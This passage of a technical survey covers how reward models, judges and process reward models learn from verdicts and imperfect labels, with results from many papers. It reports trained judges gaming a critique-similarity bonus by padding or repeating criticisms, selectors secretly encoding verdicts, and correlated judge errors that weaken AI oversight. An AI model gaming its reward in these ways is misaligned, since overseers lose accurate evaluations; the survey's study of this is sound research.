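With the critique, the teacher's most likely next word on the logic puzzles became a self-correction such as "Wait" or "But" at 23.9% of the tokens after an error, compared with 7.7% elsewhere. With the reference solution instead, the share was 4.9% in both places.

These critiques succeed where those in the AIME experiment failed, probably because they quote the error. The quote identifies where the teacher should change its probabilities, and the explanation indicates how. In effect, a judge labels the sentence containing the error and the likelihood score spreads that label over the nearby tokens, so the credit can't be much more accurate than the judge. GPT-5.2 quoted a passage within five sentences of a marked error in 57% to 67% of the failed attempts. Qwen3-1.7B, critiquing its own work,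 did so in 18% to 21%, and its critiques produced a correspondingly weaker shift of +0.16 to +0.25.

In a small experiment, Maniparambil and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 logic puzzles and tested it on larger ones. GRPO alone reached 50.9% accuracy. Adding credit from critiques raised accuracy by 5.5 points, adding credit from a teacher with the reference solution raised it by 5.8, and adding both brought it to 60.6%. The reference solution improved training about as much as the critiques did, even though it had barely helped teachers locate errors in the earlier tests. Higher accuracy after training is therefore weak evidence that a method gave credit to the right tokens.

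## Rationales derived from verdict labels

A judgement usually has reasons behind it, such as the phrases in a review that support its rating or the mistake that makes one chatbot reply worse than another. These reasons can also serve as labels, but people record verdicts far more often. Developers have therefore trained models to produce reasons using only verdicts as labels. Older methods select words from the text, and newer ones have a language model write an explanation.

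### Selecting words with the rating as the only label

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, worked with beer reviews whose writers had also rated each beer's appearance, smell and palate. They trained two networks together. A selector reads the whole review and picks some of its words, and a predictor sees only those words and predicts one of the ratings. Nobody marks which words matter. For each review, training reduces the cost

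(predicted rating − actual rating)² + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches between selected and unselected words).

The last two terms keep the selection short and favour phrases over scattered words. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁, so ten adjacent words in the middle of a review add a penalty of 14λ₁ (ten words and two switches), while ten isolated words add 50λ₁. With λ₁ = 0.0003, a value in the range they used, the penalties are about 0.004 and 0.015. A predictor that reads the full text has an average squared error of about 0.009, so scattered words have to improve the prediction a lot to be worth selecting.

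During training, the selector samples a few selections, and the update makes those with lower loss more likely. All the word choices in a selection share one loss, so the credit assignment problem arises again. An average review has 145 words and therefore 2^145 possible selections. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) points out that such a large space is hard to explore, which can make the updates very noisy.

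The method still worked well. In 994 reviews, people had marked which aspect of the beer each sentence discusses. Of the words the method selected to explain the appearance rating, 96% came from sentences about appearance. The figures were 95% for smell and 80% for palate. Selecting words by a network's attention weights gave 81% for appearance, 88% for smell and 65% for palate. The test is lenient because any word in the right sentence counts as correct.

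The results also depended on which reviews Lei and colleagues used. People who like how a beer smells tend to like how it tastes, and the correlation between two aspects' ratings averages 0.64. Because this can confuse the model, they trained on 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect, chosen so that the ratings were less correlated. They used the other aspects' ratings to choose those reviews, so the method used some information beyond the verdict itself.

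### Words that merely correlate with the label

In *Invariant Rationalization* (2020), Chang, Zhang and colleagues removed that help by training on 10,000 reviews whose ratings agreed closely. They compared the original method with two later ones. For selections of 20 words, the table gives the accuracy of the predicted verdict (positive or negative) and the share of selected words from the right sentences.

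| Method | Appearance: accuracy | Appearance: right words | Aroma: accuracy | Aroma: right words | Palate: accuracy | Palate: right words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.7% | 13.5% | 78.9% | 34.3% | 77.1% | 19.8% |
| With a complement predictor | 82.6% | 15.6% | 83.0% | 35.7% | 79.8% | 20.7% |
| Invariant | 81.3% | 58.0% | 81.9% | 42.7% | 80.5% | 44.0% |

With the original method, the predictor gets the appearance verdict right 78% of the time, even though most of the words it uses describe something other than appearance. This problem is almost undetectable from the verdict's accuracy alone.

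An example from the same paper shows why. Suppose that remarks about smell are positive half the time and agree with the smell rating 90% of the time, and that the reviewer's overall remark, which the smell rating influences, also agrees with that rating 90% of the time. Both remarks predict the rating equally well, so selecting the remark about smell gives no lower training loss than selecting the overall remark.

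Chang and colleagues separate causes of the rating from its consequences by comparing groups of data, which they call environments. For instance, reviews of another brand might praise the smell 60% of the time instead of 50%. A positive remark about smell still goes with a good rating 90% of the time, but a positive overall remark now does so 92.6% of the time. A cause keeps the same relation to the rating across brands, while a consequence's relation to it shifts.

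Their method trains two predictors on the selected words and gives one of them the review's group as an extra input. If that input improves the prediction, the meaning of the selected words must vary between groups, and the method penalizes the selector.

In a second test, they planted a false clue in film reviews by adding a comma or full stop before each sentence. The mark matched the verdict 90% of the time in one half of the training data and 70% in the other. In the test reviews, it usually matched the opposite verdict. The original method selected planted marks in 78% of these reviews and was 72% accurate, while the invariant method selected none and was 87% accurate.

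The remedy requires groups in which the false clue matches the verdict at different rates. If the marks had matched the verdict 90% of the time in both halves, and the halves were otherwise alike, the penalty would not have excluded the marks. Somebody also has to supply the group labels. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021) later applied the same method to classifiers of toxic language.

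### Encoding the verdict in the choice of words

The selector reads the whole text, so it can learn to predict the verdict itself and signal it to the predictor through its choice of words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives the example of a selector that picks the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. This selection is as short as possible and predicts the verdict perfectly, but doesn't explain it. Similarly, when a real review called a beer's appearance "pretty gross", the original method left that phrase out and selected fragments such as "yellow" and "no".

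The proposed remedy adds a complement predictor, a third network trained to predict the verdict from the unselected words. Training penalizes the selector if this network does nearly as well as the main predictor. Under the first-word code, the unselected words would include "pretty gross", which the complement predictor could use to predict the verdict. With the complement predictor added, the selection for that review included "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

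This remedy works against the previous one because it pushes the selector to take everything that predicts the verdict, including false clues. Chang and colleagues left the method out of the film-review test because it would have had to select all the planted punctuation. In the beer table, the method has the highest accuracy for two of the three aspects, but its share of correct words is barely higher than the original method's.

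### Plausible and faithful reasons

The ERASER benchmark (DeYoung et al., 2020) helped establish a distinction that applies to both failures. A rationale is plausible if it matches what people would mark as the reason, and faithful if it shows what the model relied on. ERASER measures plausibility by comparing the selected words with those that people selected. It measures faithfulness by deleting words and checking the model's confidence, which should fall sharply when the selected words are removed but only slightly when all the other words are.

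The planted full stop is a faithful rationale but not a plausible one. It helps a developer audit the classifier, because it exposes the false clue. But a developer who converts verdicts into fine labels usually wants to know which words make the review negative, and the full stop doesn't show that.

Selector-predictor methods give a weaker guarantee of faithfulness than they seem to. The predictor receives only the selected words, so it must rely on them, but the selector can base the verdict on words it then leaves out, as it does in the first-word code.

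### Written reasons that end in the right answer

A language model can write its reasons in full sentences, which may draw on facts and inferences that the text doesn't contain. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, trained a model to do this from a large set of questions with answers and about ten worked examples. The method repeats a simple loop:

1. The model writes a rationale and an answer for each question.
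2. The developer keeps the rationales that end in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the developer shows it the right answer and asks for a rationale again. If the new rationale ends in that answer, it joins the training set without the hint, as though the model had found it unaided.
4. The developer fine-tunes the original model on everything kept, and uses the result for the next round.

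This method reached 72.5% accuracy with a 6-billion-parameter model on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Fine-tuning the same model to answer directly gave about 60%, and a fine-tuned model 30 times larger reached 73.0%.

Zelikman and colleagues assume that rationales leading to right answers are better than those leading to wrong ones. They show that the loop approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so every sentence of a kept rationale gets the same credit, as in GRPO. They acknowledge that many poor rationales are kept when there are only two possible answers, and leave open how to filter them out.

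A generative reward model is a language model that compares two replies by writing a critique and then naming the better one, so there are usually only two possible verdicts. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) applied the STaR filter to such models. More recent ones mostly learn by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each verdict that matches the human preference. In both cases, only the verdict determines whether a critique is kept or rewarded.

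### How much the answer filter removes

Let v be the share of a judge's critiques that are valid, and suppose that valid critiques always lead to the right verdict. Invalid ones reach it with probability g. The share of valid critiques among those the filter keeps is then

v / (v + (1 − v) · g).

Suppose half the critiques are valid and always reach the right verdict, while the rest guess between two replies. Then the share of critiques with the right verdict that are valid is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 67%. If the invalid critiques reach the right verdict only 1% of the time, that share is 0.5 / 0.505, or 99%.

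| Chance that invalid reasoning reaches the right result | 20% valid before filtering | 50% valid | 80% valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 99% | 99.8% |
| 20% (a guess among five options) | 56% | 83% | 95% |
| 50% (a guess between two) | 33% | 67% | 89% |

The filter helps least with weak judges on two-way choices, where a developer needs it most. It also helps very little in step 3 of STaR, because a model that has seen the answer will nearly always end with it. As a result, g is close to 1 and the kept rationales are hardly better than the unfiltered ones.

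Reinforcement learning repeats this selection many times, so even a weak preference for valid critiques could add up. The strength of that preference depends on how much more reward careful critiques receive. If careful checking predicts the human preference 80% of the time and "choose the longer reply" predicts it 75% of the time, careful checking is rewarded only five percentage points more often. It is also harder to learn, so training may well produce a model that chooses the longer reply.

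### Right preferences with flawed critiques

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) measured how often judges reach the right verdict with a poor critique. It used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people recorded which of two replies they preferred and why. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each judge's critique with the human's reasons. The critique was flawed for 26.1% of the right verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 33.6% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% of those from RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on verdicts.

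In one illustration, two replies explain the causes of the French Revolution. The judge calls both factually correct and prefers the first for its structure. The human annotator also prefers the first, but does so because the second contains historical errors.

These figures fit the guessing account surprisingly well. Wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques, which makes it possible to estimate g. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 82.1% of HelpSteer3 pairs and wrong on 17.9%. If 26.1% of its right verdicts rested on flawed critiques, those cases make up 21.4% of all pairs. Flawed critiques therefore led to the right verdict about 54% of the time. The same calculation gives 58% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 45% for RM-R1, so all three rates are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

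However, "flawed" here means that the critique did not match the human one closely enough. A judge that finds a real fault the annotator missed can fail this test. Wang, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand, and the measure agreed with their labels on 45. That supports the general picture, but the sample is too small to read much into differences of a few points.

The same 49 cases also show how much the human critiques contribute. When Gemini 2.5 Pro assessed a critique without seeing the human one, it agreed with the hand labels in only 36 cases. GPT-5 mini agreed in 42 cases when it could use the human critique, but in 24 without it, which is no better than chance.

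### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

Training a judge on verdicts can make its reasons worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show this in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* with a measure they call rationale consistency. They used GPT-5 to break each human explanation in HelpSteer3 into separate points and kept the cases with three to seven points. The judge being tested lists five reasons, and another model matches them one-to-one with the human points. The score is the share of human points matched.

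In one case, the task was to write advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. Annotators preferred the second reply and gave four reasons, including that the first reply omits the game's name and exceeds the limit. OpenAI's o3 also chose the second reply and gave three of the same reasons. The smaller o3-mini made the same choice but praised the emoji and layout, and gave none of the annotators' reasons. Across the whole benchmark, the two models' verdicts were about equally accurate, but the consistency of o3-mini's reasons with the annotators' was almost 50% lower than o3's.

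The best of the 19 models, all released in 2025 or shortly before, scored only about 0.4. The score drops when a judge leaves something out, but it doesn't measure whether the judge's other reasons are true, so 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of the reasons were wrong. Wang, Liu and colleagues call right verdicts with poor reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that usually means a model is pretending to share its developers' goals. Their experiments give no evidence of pretence, and a judge that has learned shortcuts would produce the same results.

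They then trained a judge with 30 billion parameters in two ways. One version earned a reward only for the right verdict. The other earned

(score for the reasons) × (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0).

The score for the reasons is average precision, which is higher when the matching reasons come first. A judge that guesses the right verdict but gives no matching reasons scores 0. For a case with four human points, a judge whose first and third reasons match scores (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If its fourth and fifth reasons match instead, it scores (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.16.

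| | Before training | Verdict reward only | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy on RM-Bench | – | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| Accuracy on JudgeBench | – | 75.7% | 82.0% |

During training, both versions matched the human verdicts about equally often, so the verdict reward did not reflect the decline in the reasons. The share of reasons that praised one reply without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% under the verdict reward and fell to 0.05% under the combined reward.

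The higher consistency on HelpSteer3 is unsurprising, since training rewarded it directly, and the gain on creative writing is small. The accuracy gains are better evidence, because JudgeBench uses pairs in which one reply is verifiably correct, so a judge can't do well there merely by imitating annotators' reasons. When each judge served as the reward model for training a chatbot, the judge trained with the combined reward produced the better chatbot, which scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for the other.

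Rewarding only the reasons failed because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted them. Wang, Wang and colleagues also give no credit for the critique when the verdict is wrong. Their reward is more lenient when the verdict is right, since the judge receives 1 regardless of the critique, plus a bonus if the critique resembles the human one. A lucky guess is therefore still rewarded.

Human critiques covered only 36,000 of their 164,000 training pairs. For the rest, they trained a second model to predict the bonus and kept updating it as the judge changed. On seven benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 61.6% without the bonus and 63.4% with it. (The paper gives the second average as 64.8%, but its figures for the individual benchmarks average 63.4%.)

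The judge also learned to exploit the bonus. When the similarity measure counted only how many human points a critique covered, the judge listed as many criticisms as it could. When the measure also penalised extra points, long training led the judge to repeat the same criticism.

A critic can locate an error correctly and still explain it wrongly. In one example from *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a critic correctly picks step 2 of a solution to a handshake problem as the first error. It then misunderstands the problem and gives 22 as the corrected answer, when the right answer is 12. The critic would get full marks on ProcessBench but fail the paper's stricter test, which also requires a correction that leads to a valid solution.

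### Right answers from wrong reasoning in mathematics

Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that mathematics largely escapes this problem because open-ended answers are hard to guess. In their tests, right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare. Zhang and colleagues at Qwen instead found flawed steps in a substantial share of solutions with right answers, and the share grew as the problems got harder. The ProcessBench study, by an overlapping team, quantifies the same pattern. The studies differ in several ways.

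| | Wang, Wang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues (ProcessBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | MATH-500 | GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench, Omni-MATH | the same four sets |
| Solutions written by | several models | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | twelve open Qwen and Llama models |
| Reasoning checked by | Gemini 2.5 Pro, against a reference solution | human annotators | at least three experts per solution, with a reference solution |
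| Right answers with flawed reasoning | extremely rare | substantial, rising with difficulty | 3.5% on GSM8K to 51.8% on Omni-MATH |

Difficulty explains only part of the disagreement. MATH-500 is a sample of MATH, and the ProcessBench experts found flaws in nearly a fifth of the MATH solutions that reached the right answer.

How the studies checked the reasoning probably matters more. A language-model judge that compares a solution with a reference may accept one that reaches the same answer by a similar route. The ProcessBench experts also counted unwarranted assumptions and missing justifications as errors, which such a comparison can easily overlook. Their figures may even be too low, because the solutions dropped for lack of agreement were probably flawed more often than the rest. Among the Omni-MATH solutions that stayed in the benchmark, the first three experts agreed on 80% of the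 sound ones but only 48% of the flawed ones.

The choice of models could also contribute, since newer models make fewer mistakes on MATH-level problems. But *FAPO* still found the problem in several models newer than those of 2024. Within ProcessBench, the share rose with difficulty for every generator, and no generator was much worse than the rest.

The human annotation is better evidence of how often right answers rest on wrong reasoning. The model-checked result supports only the narrower claim that gross mismatches are rare on MATH-500. It also doesn't show exactly how much worse the problem is in judging than in mathematics, because the mathematics test measured whether a solution was valid, while the judging test measured whether a critique resembled a human one.

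The explanation based on guessing is also incomplete. The answer to an olympiad problem is no easier to guess at random than the answer to a grade-school one, yet flawed reasoning often reaches it. Flawed solutions are rarely random guesses; the model may assume without proof that a maximum occurs at the symmetric point, or extend a pattern from three small cases, and be right. If a model answers 30% of Omni-MATH problems correctly and 51.8% of those solutions contain an error, then 18% of its flawed solutions reach the right answer, which is close to the rate for guessing among five options. A developer who keeps this model's solutions with right answers as examples of good reasoning would keep slightly more flawed solutions than sound ones.

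## What an oversight model inherits from its labeller

A PRM trained on derived labels learns the labeller's mistakes along with its knowledge. Which mistakes it learns depends on whether it can predict them from the text, and this relationship can be stated precisely for the usual training loss.

Suppose a labeller marks a given step, in its context, "right" with probability m. If the PRM gives the step a score of r, the cross-entropy loss averages

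−m · log r − (1 − m) · log(1 − r).

This is lowest when r = m, so the best score is the expected label. The truth about the step affects that score only by affecting the label.

Let c be the probability that the step is correct, given everything in the text that the PRM can make use of. Let a be the labeller's false-positive rate (the share of wrong steps it marks right) and b its false-negative rate (the share of right steps it marks wrong). Then

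m = c(1 − b) + (1 − c)a = a + (1 − a − b)c.

### When the ranking of steps survives

If a and b are the same for every step and add up to less than 1, m increases linearly with c. The PRM then ranks steps as it would with perfect labels, but its scores are on a different scale. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, scores run from 0.3 to 0.9, and a step that is equally likely to be right or wrong gets 0.6. A developer who flags scores below 0.5 will miss errors, but a small set of human labels is enough to find a better threshold. If a and b add up to 1, the labels carry no information, and if the sum is greater than 1, the ranking is reversed.

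The error rates of rollout labels vary, because how often a completer fails depends on the problem, and how often it repairs a mistake depends on the kind of mistake. The table gives the chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds, which is also the score an ideal PRM would learn. The success rates in brackets are invented.

| | Right step | Wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | over 99.9% (success rate 90%) | 90% (25%) |
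| Hard problem | 57% (10%) | 8% (1%) |

Within each problem, the right step still scores higher than the wrong one. But the wrong step on the easy problem scores 0.90 and the right step on the hard problem scores 0.57, so no threshold accepts that right step and rejects that wrong one. Soft labels also rank the wrong step above the right one, at 0.25 and 0.10.

Comparing only solutions to the same problem avoids part of this. But attempts at the same problem can include both an arithmetic slip and a sound but unusual approach, and a completer may correct the slip a quarter of the time while finishing from the sound approach only a tenth of the time.

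More data of the same kind brings the PRM closer to m, not to c. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves a version of this for a regression model, where training on biased labels does not converge on the true function, however many labels there are. The Qwen experiments are consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues trained one PRM on 860,000 rollout-labelled solutions and another on at least 3 million solutions (six to eight for each of about 500,000 problems). The two averaged 40.1 and 40.2 on ProcessBench. Zhang and colleagues say that more data still helps, because the PRM they trained on the 440,000 Math-Shepherd solutions averaged only 28.9. But that dataset came from different generators and completers, so its size may not explain the lower score.

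### Opposite errors from the same base model

If PRMs inherit their labellers' errors, the same model trained on different labels should fail in different ways. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on three sets of labels. The table gives the share of sound solutions each PRM passes and the share of errors it locates.

| Training labels | GSM8K: passes | GSM8K: locates | OlympiadBench: passes | OlympiadBench: locates |
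|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (PRM800K) | 95.3% | 53.1% | 87.3% | 35.7% |
| Rollouts by Qwen models | 91.2% | 62.3% | 41.3% | 12.7% |
| Rollouts from Math-Shepherd | 95.9% | 46.4% | 93.8% | 7.4% |

The second PRM often rejected sound olympiad solutions, as described earlier, which is what we would expect if its completer often failed on hard problems. Olympiad solutions also tend to be longer, which gives any PRM more chances to flag a correct step, but the human-labelled PRM was tested on the same solutions and lost only eight points. Xie and colleagues saw a similar decline in their rollout-trained PRM, which passed 92.7% of sound solutions on GSM8K and 54.6% on Omni-MATH.

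The Math-Shepherd labels produced a PRM with the opposite fault. It passes nearly everything, so it misses nearly every olympiad error. A high false-positive rate in the labels would explain this, and the completers had seen the problems in training, which makes them more likely to reach the right answer even after a wrong step. The older generators may also have made cruder mistakes than those in the test, and the PRM may have learned to detect only crude ones.

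### Flawed solutions with right answers

Labels derived from outcomes are least reliable when a flawed solution reaches the right answer. ProcessBench contains 521 such solutions. Zhang and colleagues tested open PRMs on them, and all except the two released by the Qwen team located the error in fewer than half on average. Most of the others averaged between 4% and 28%, and the one trained on human labels averaged 38%.

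Many of the PRMs rarely locate errors in any solution, so these low figures alone don't show that the right answer caused them to miss errors. Comparing these figures with those for all flawed solutions, most of which have wrong answers, separates the two explanations better.

| PRM | Labels | MATH: all flawed | MATH: flawed, right answer | Omni-MATH: all flawed | Omni-MATH: flawed, right answer |
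|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | rollouts | 18.0% | 12.8% | 14.2% | 14.7% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | rollouts | 21.7% | 13.8% | 9.6% | 10.0% |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | whole answers | 33.3% | 25.5% | 21.9% | 20.1% |
| Qwen 7B on PRM800K | humans | 48.0% | 50.0% | 29.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen 7B, released version | rollouts filtered by a judge | 68.0% | 68.1% | 55.2% | 56.0% |

On MATH, the three PRMs with outcome-derived labels do worse when the answer is right, while the human-labelled PRM and the filtered one do not. This is what we would expect if PRMs inherit errors from their labeller. The evidence is modest, since only 94 MATH solutions are of this kind and each figure for them has a margin of error of roughly six to ten points. On Omni-MATH, whether the answer is right makes almost no difference. The PRMs seem to fail there because the mathematics is too hard for them.

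### Drift towards outcome scoring

A PRM can also fail by basing its scores mostly on the answer instead of the steps. Zhang and colleagues checked where each PRM's lowest score fell in solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. For four open PRMs (both EurusPRM versions, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B), it fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. The share was much lower for the Qwen team's PRMs. Developers usually rank a solution by the product or the minimum of its step scores, so a very low final score can decide its rank, and the PRM then works much like an ORM.

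Zhang and colleagues attribute PRMs' drift towards judging outcomes to the way developers tune them, which is to maximise how often the chosen solution has the right answer. Rollout labels would push PRMs in the same direction even without such tuning, because the last step's label is the outcome itself. In solution A of Ana's problem (whose steps give 12, 7 and 12, when the right answer is 13), the soft labels were 0.875, 0.25 and 0. A PRM that had learned these labels perfectly would give its lowest score to the last step, not to the false subtraction before it. Zhang and colleagues also found that, for rollout-trained PRMs, ranking solutions by the last step's score alone works better than ranking them by the product or minimum of the step scores, while the reverse holds for PRMs trained on labels from humans or judges. This suggests that rollout-trained PRMs learned value, as their labels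 defined it.

Human labels may not prevent the drift entirely. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) used human raters to check the steps of solutions, sorted the solutions by whether the reasoning and the answer were right, and scored them with two PRMs, one of them trained on PRM800K. It concluded that outcome signals still dominated the rewards. The answer is a useful clue to whether a solution contains an error, and training won't teach a model to ignore it unless the data include enough cases where it misleads. PRM800K has few such cases because it contains few solutions with right answers.

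### Over-crediting

A PRM trained on accurate labels can still accept too many wrong steps. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, note that 73.1% of the step labels in PRM800K mark the step as right, although most of the solutions fail. They argue that cross-entropy training on such imbalanced labels leads PRMs to over-credit plausible but wrong steps. On PRMBench, a test of step-level judgement, the released Qwen 7B PRM accepts 95.4% of right steps but catches only 30.7% of wrong ones, and ReasonEval-7B catches only 21.2%. GenPRM-7B, which writes an analysis before it scores, catches 73.9% of wrong steps but accepts only 52.3% of right ones.

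An excess of right steps in the training data raises a PRM's scores. At 73.1%, right steps outnumber wrong ones by 2.7 to 1. If a step has a feature that is twice as common among wrong steps as among right ones, the odds that it is right fall to 1.36 to 1, or 58%, so a PRM with a threshold of 0.5 accepts it. With equal numbers of right and wrong steps in the training data, the same feature would lower the score to 33%. Rollout labels can be far more imbalanced. In the image dataset described earlier, only 3.6% of the steps were labelled wrong, so a PRM trained on it without rebalancing would flag a step only if its features were at least 27 times as common among wrong steps as among right ones.

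This kind of leniency is a matter of scale, like a constant false-positive rate, and a higher threshold would correct it. Imbalance is probably not the only cause, because GPT-4o, a general model that Agrawal and colleagues include for comparison, is also lenient (82.9% and 58.2%).

Their remedy, PRISM, trains on pairs of steps that follow the same opening, one right and one wrong, with the loss

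−log σ(r(right step) − r(wrong step)).

Every pair contains one step of each kind, so the imbalance disappears. PRM800K yields about 26,000 pairs. Agrawal and colleagues expand these to about 220,000 by treating a later step from the same solution as a wrong choice at the current point. The share of wrong steps that the PRM accepts on PRMBench fell from 69.3% to 47.1%.

The added pairs change what the score means. A later step can be true but premature, so the PRM learns to give some true statements lower scores. Comparing pairs also doesn't correct mislabelled steps. If the labeller consistently credits one kind of error, the PRM learns to give that error higher scores.

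### Solutions from unfamiliar generators

A PRM learns from the solutions of particular generators, and it may pick up features that correlate with errors in those generators' solutions but not in others'. In an early example from *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024), a PRM trained on solutions from a weak Mistral model helped less when choosing among solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL. The paper suggests that the PRM may have learned only the weak model's behaviour. The PRM still helped somewhat, and another PRM trained on a weaker model's solutions could still guide a stronger generator.

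Labels that record value have a second problem, which is that they depend on the completer's chance of success. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) compared PRM scores with the measured success rates of several generators. The PRMs consistently overestimated those rates, most of all for weaker models. A strong completer may succeed 80% of the time from a step where a weak model succeeds only 30% of the time, but the PRM receives the same text in both cases. Recalibrating the PRMs brought the average error close to zero across models and datasets.

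Format matters as well. Gao and colleagues blame part of the implicit PRM's weakness on ProcessBench's untagged steps. With the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the implicit PRM was only two points behind Q-RM at choosing among tagged answers but almost 13 points behind at locating errors in the untagged solutions. The task changed along with the format, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites a cleaner comparison, in which implicit reward models lost up to 7% of their accuracy on responses from a different generator, more than explicit ones did.

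Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, changed the form of solutions without changing their correctness. They found that the scores of five PRMs shifted, and that each PRM had its own weaknesses. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tries to reduce such shifts by showing the PRM similar questions and steps when it scores, and reports gains on several datasets.

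### Errors that models share

A language-model judge is most dangerous as a labeller when it makes the same mistakes as the generator, because its false-positive rate is then highest on the steps the generator gets wrong.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake. On one leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even from different companies.

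These figures weaken one argument for consensus filtering. In the earlier example, where rollouts and judge erred independently, 94% of the flawed solutions that passed the filter had the right label. If the two gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time when both were wrong, that share would fall to 78%. Rollouts and judges work differently, so their errors may overlap less than those of two models answering a question, but the Qwen team used models from one family for both.

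Shared errors also distort how a judge scores other models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judges marked other models' free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama answered more of the same questions correctly in multiple-choice form (51% against 41%).

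To test this across all pairs, they measured similarity as

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. On yes-or-no questions, two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate agree 82% of the time. If they actually agree 91% of the time, their similarity is 0.5. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, and the correlation remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' accuracy. Among 130 models, similarity rose with capability.

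More judges help less than their number suggests. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from small open models, which makes them worth 3.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts its nine at 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of its items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item in total. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors also correlate between language-model judges and specialised decision models.

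Frontier judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate on 400 pairs of replies, but their errors correlated at 0.56 and coincided 7.7 times as often as they would by chance.

Part of the correlation between the frontier models' errors could come from the benchmark. Suppose 4% of its reference labels are wrong, and three judges independently misjudge 4% of the pairs. Each judge then appears to be 92% accurate, and their apparent errors correlate at 0.46, because all three are usually marked wrong on the mislabelled pairs. Hossain and colleagues checked that flipping some labels hardly changes the result for the open models, but those models are only 63% accurate, so a few wrong labels have little effect on their result. The paper doesn't establish what causes the frontier correlation.

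Adding five open judges to six frontier ones raised the panel's equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. On this benchmark, a majority vote of the three frontier judges alone was still more accurate than one of the mixed panel, 93.3% against 91.5%. On a second benchmark, about safety, the frontier judges were less accurate, and the mixed panel did better than they did, 71.3% against 68.0%. Diversity seems to help most where no single judge is very accurate.

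### Preference leakage

Judges can also favour models trained on their own outputs or on those of related models. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a student model, one on GPT-4o's answers to 30,000 prompts and the other on Gemini 1.5's. Both teachers then judged the students against each other. To compute the leakage score, take the percentage by which each student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two judges, then average the two percentages. If each student wins 60% of the time under its own teacher and 40% under the other, its average win rate is 50% and the score is 20%.

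| Relation between data source and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data source trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

For GPT-4o paired with Llama 3.3, the score was close to zero even when the teacher and judge were the same model. The two models may have similar preferences. The score compares two judges, so any bias they share cancels out, and a score of zero could mean either that they share a bias or that neither has one.

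The score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the students learned through DPO from the judges' preferences between other models' answers, rather than from the judges' own writing. Labels apparently pass on less of a judge's taste than its writing does. This is mildly reassuring for a developer who uses a judge to label steps, though the test did not include step scores.

The leakage comes largely from style. The judges could not recognise their own students' answers better than chance, but a small trained classifier could tell three students apart 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was smallest on mathematical questions and larger on writing and programming, so the mathematical experiments behind most PRMs probably understate it for other tasks.

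### When a student exceeds its labeller

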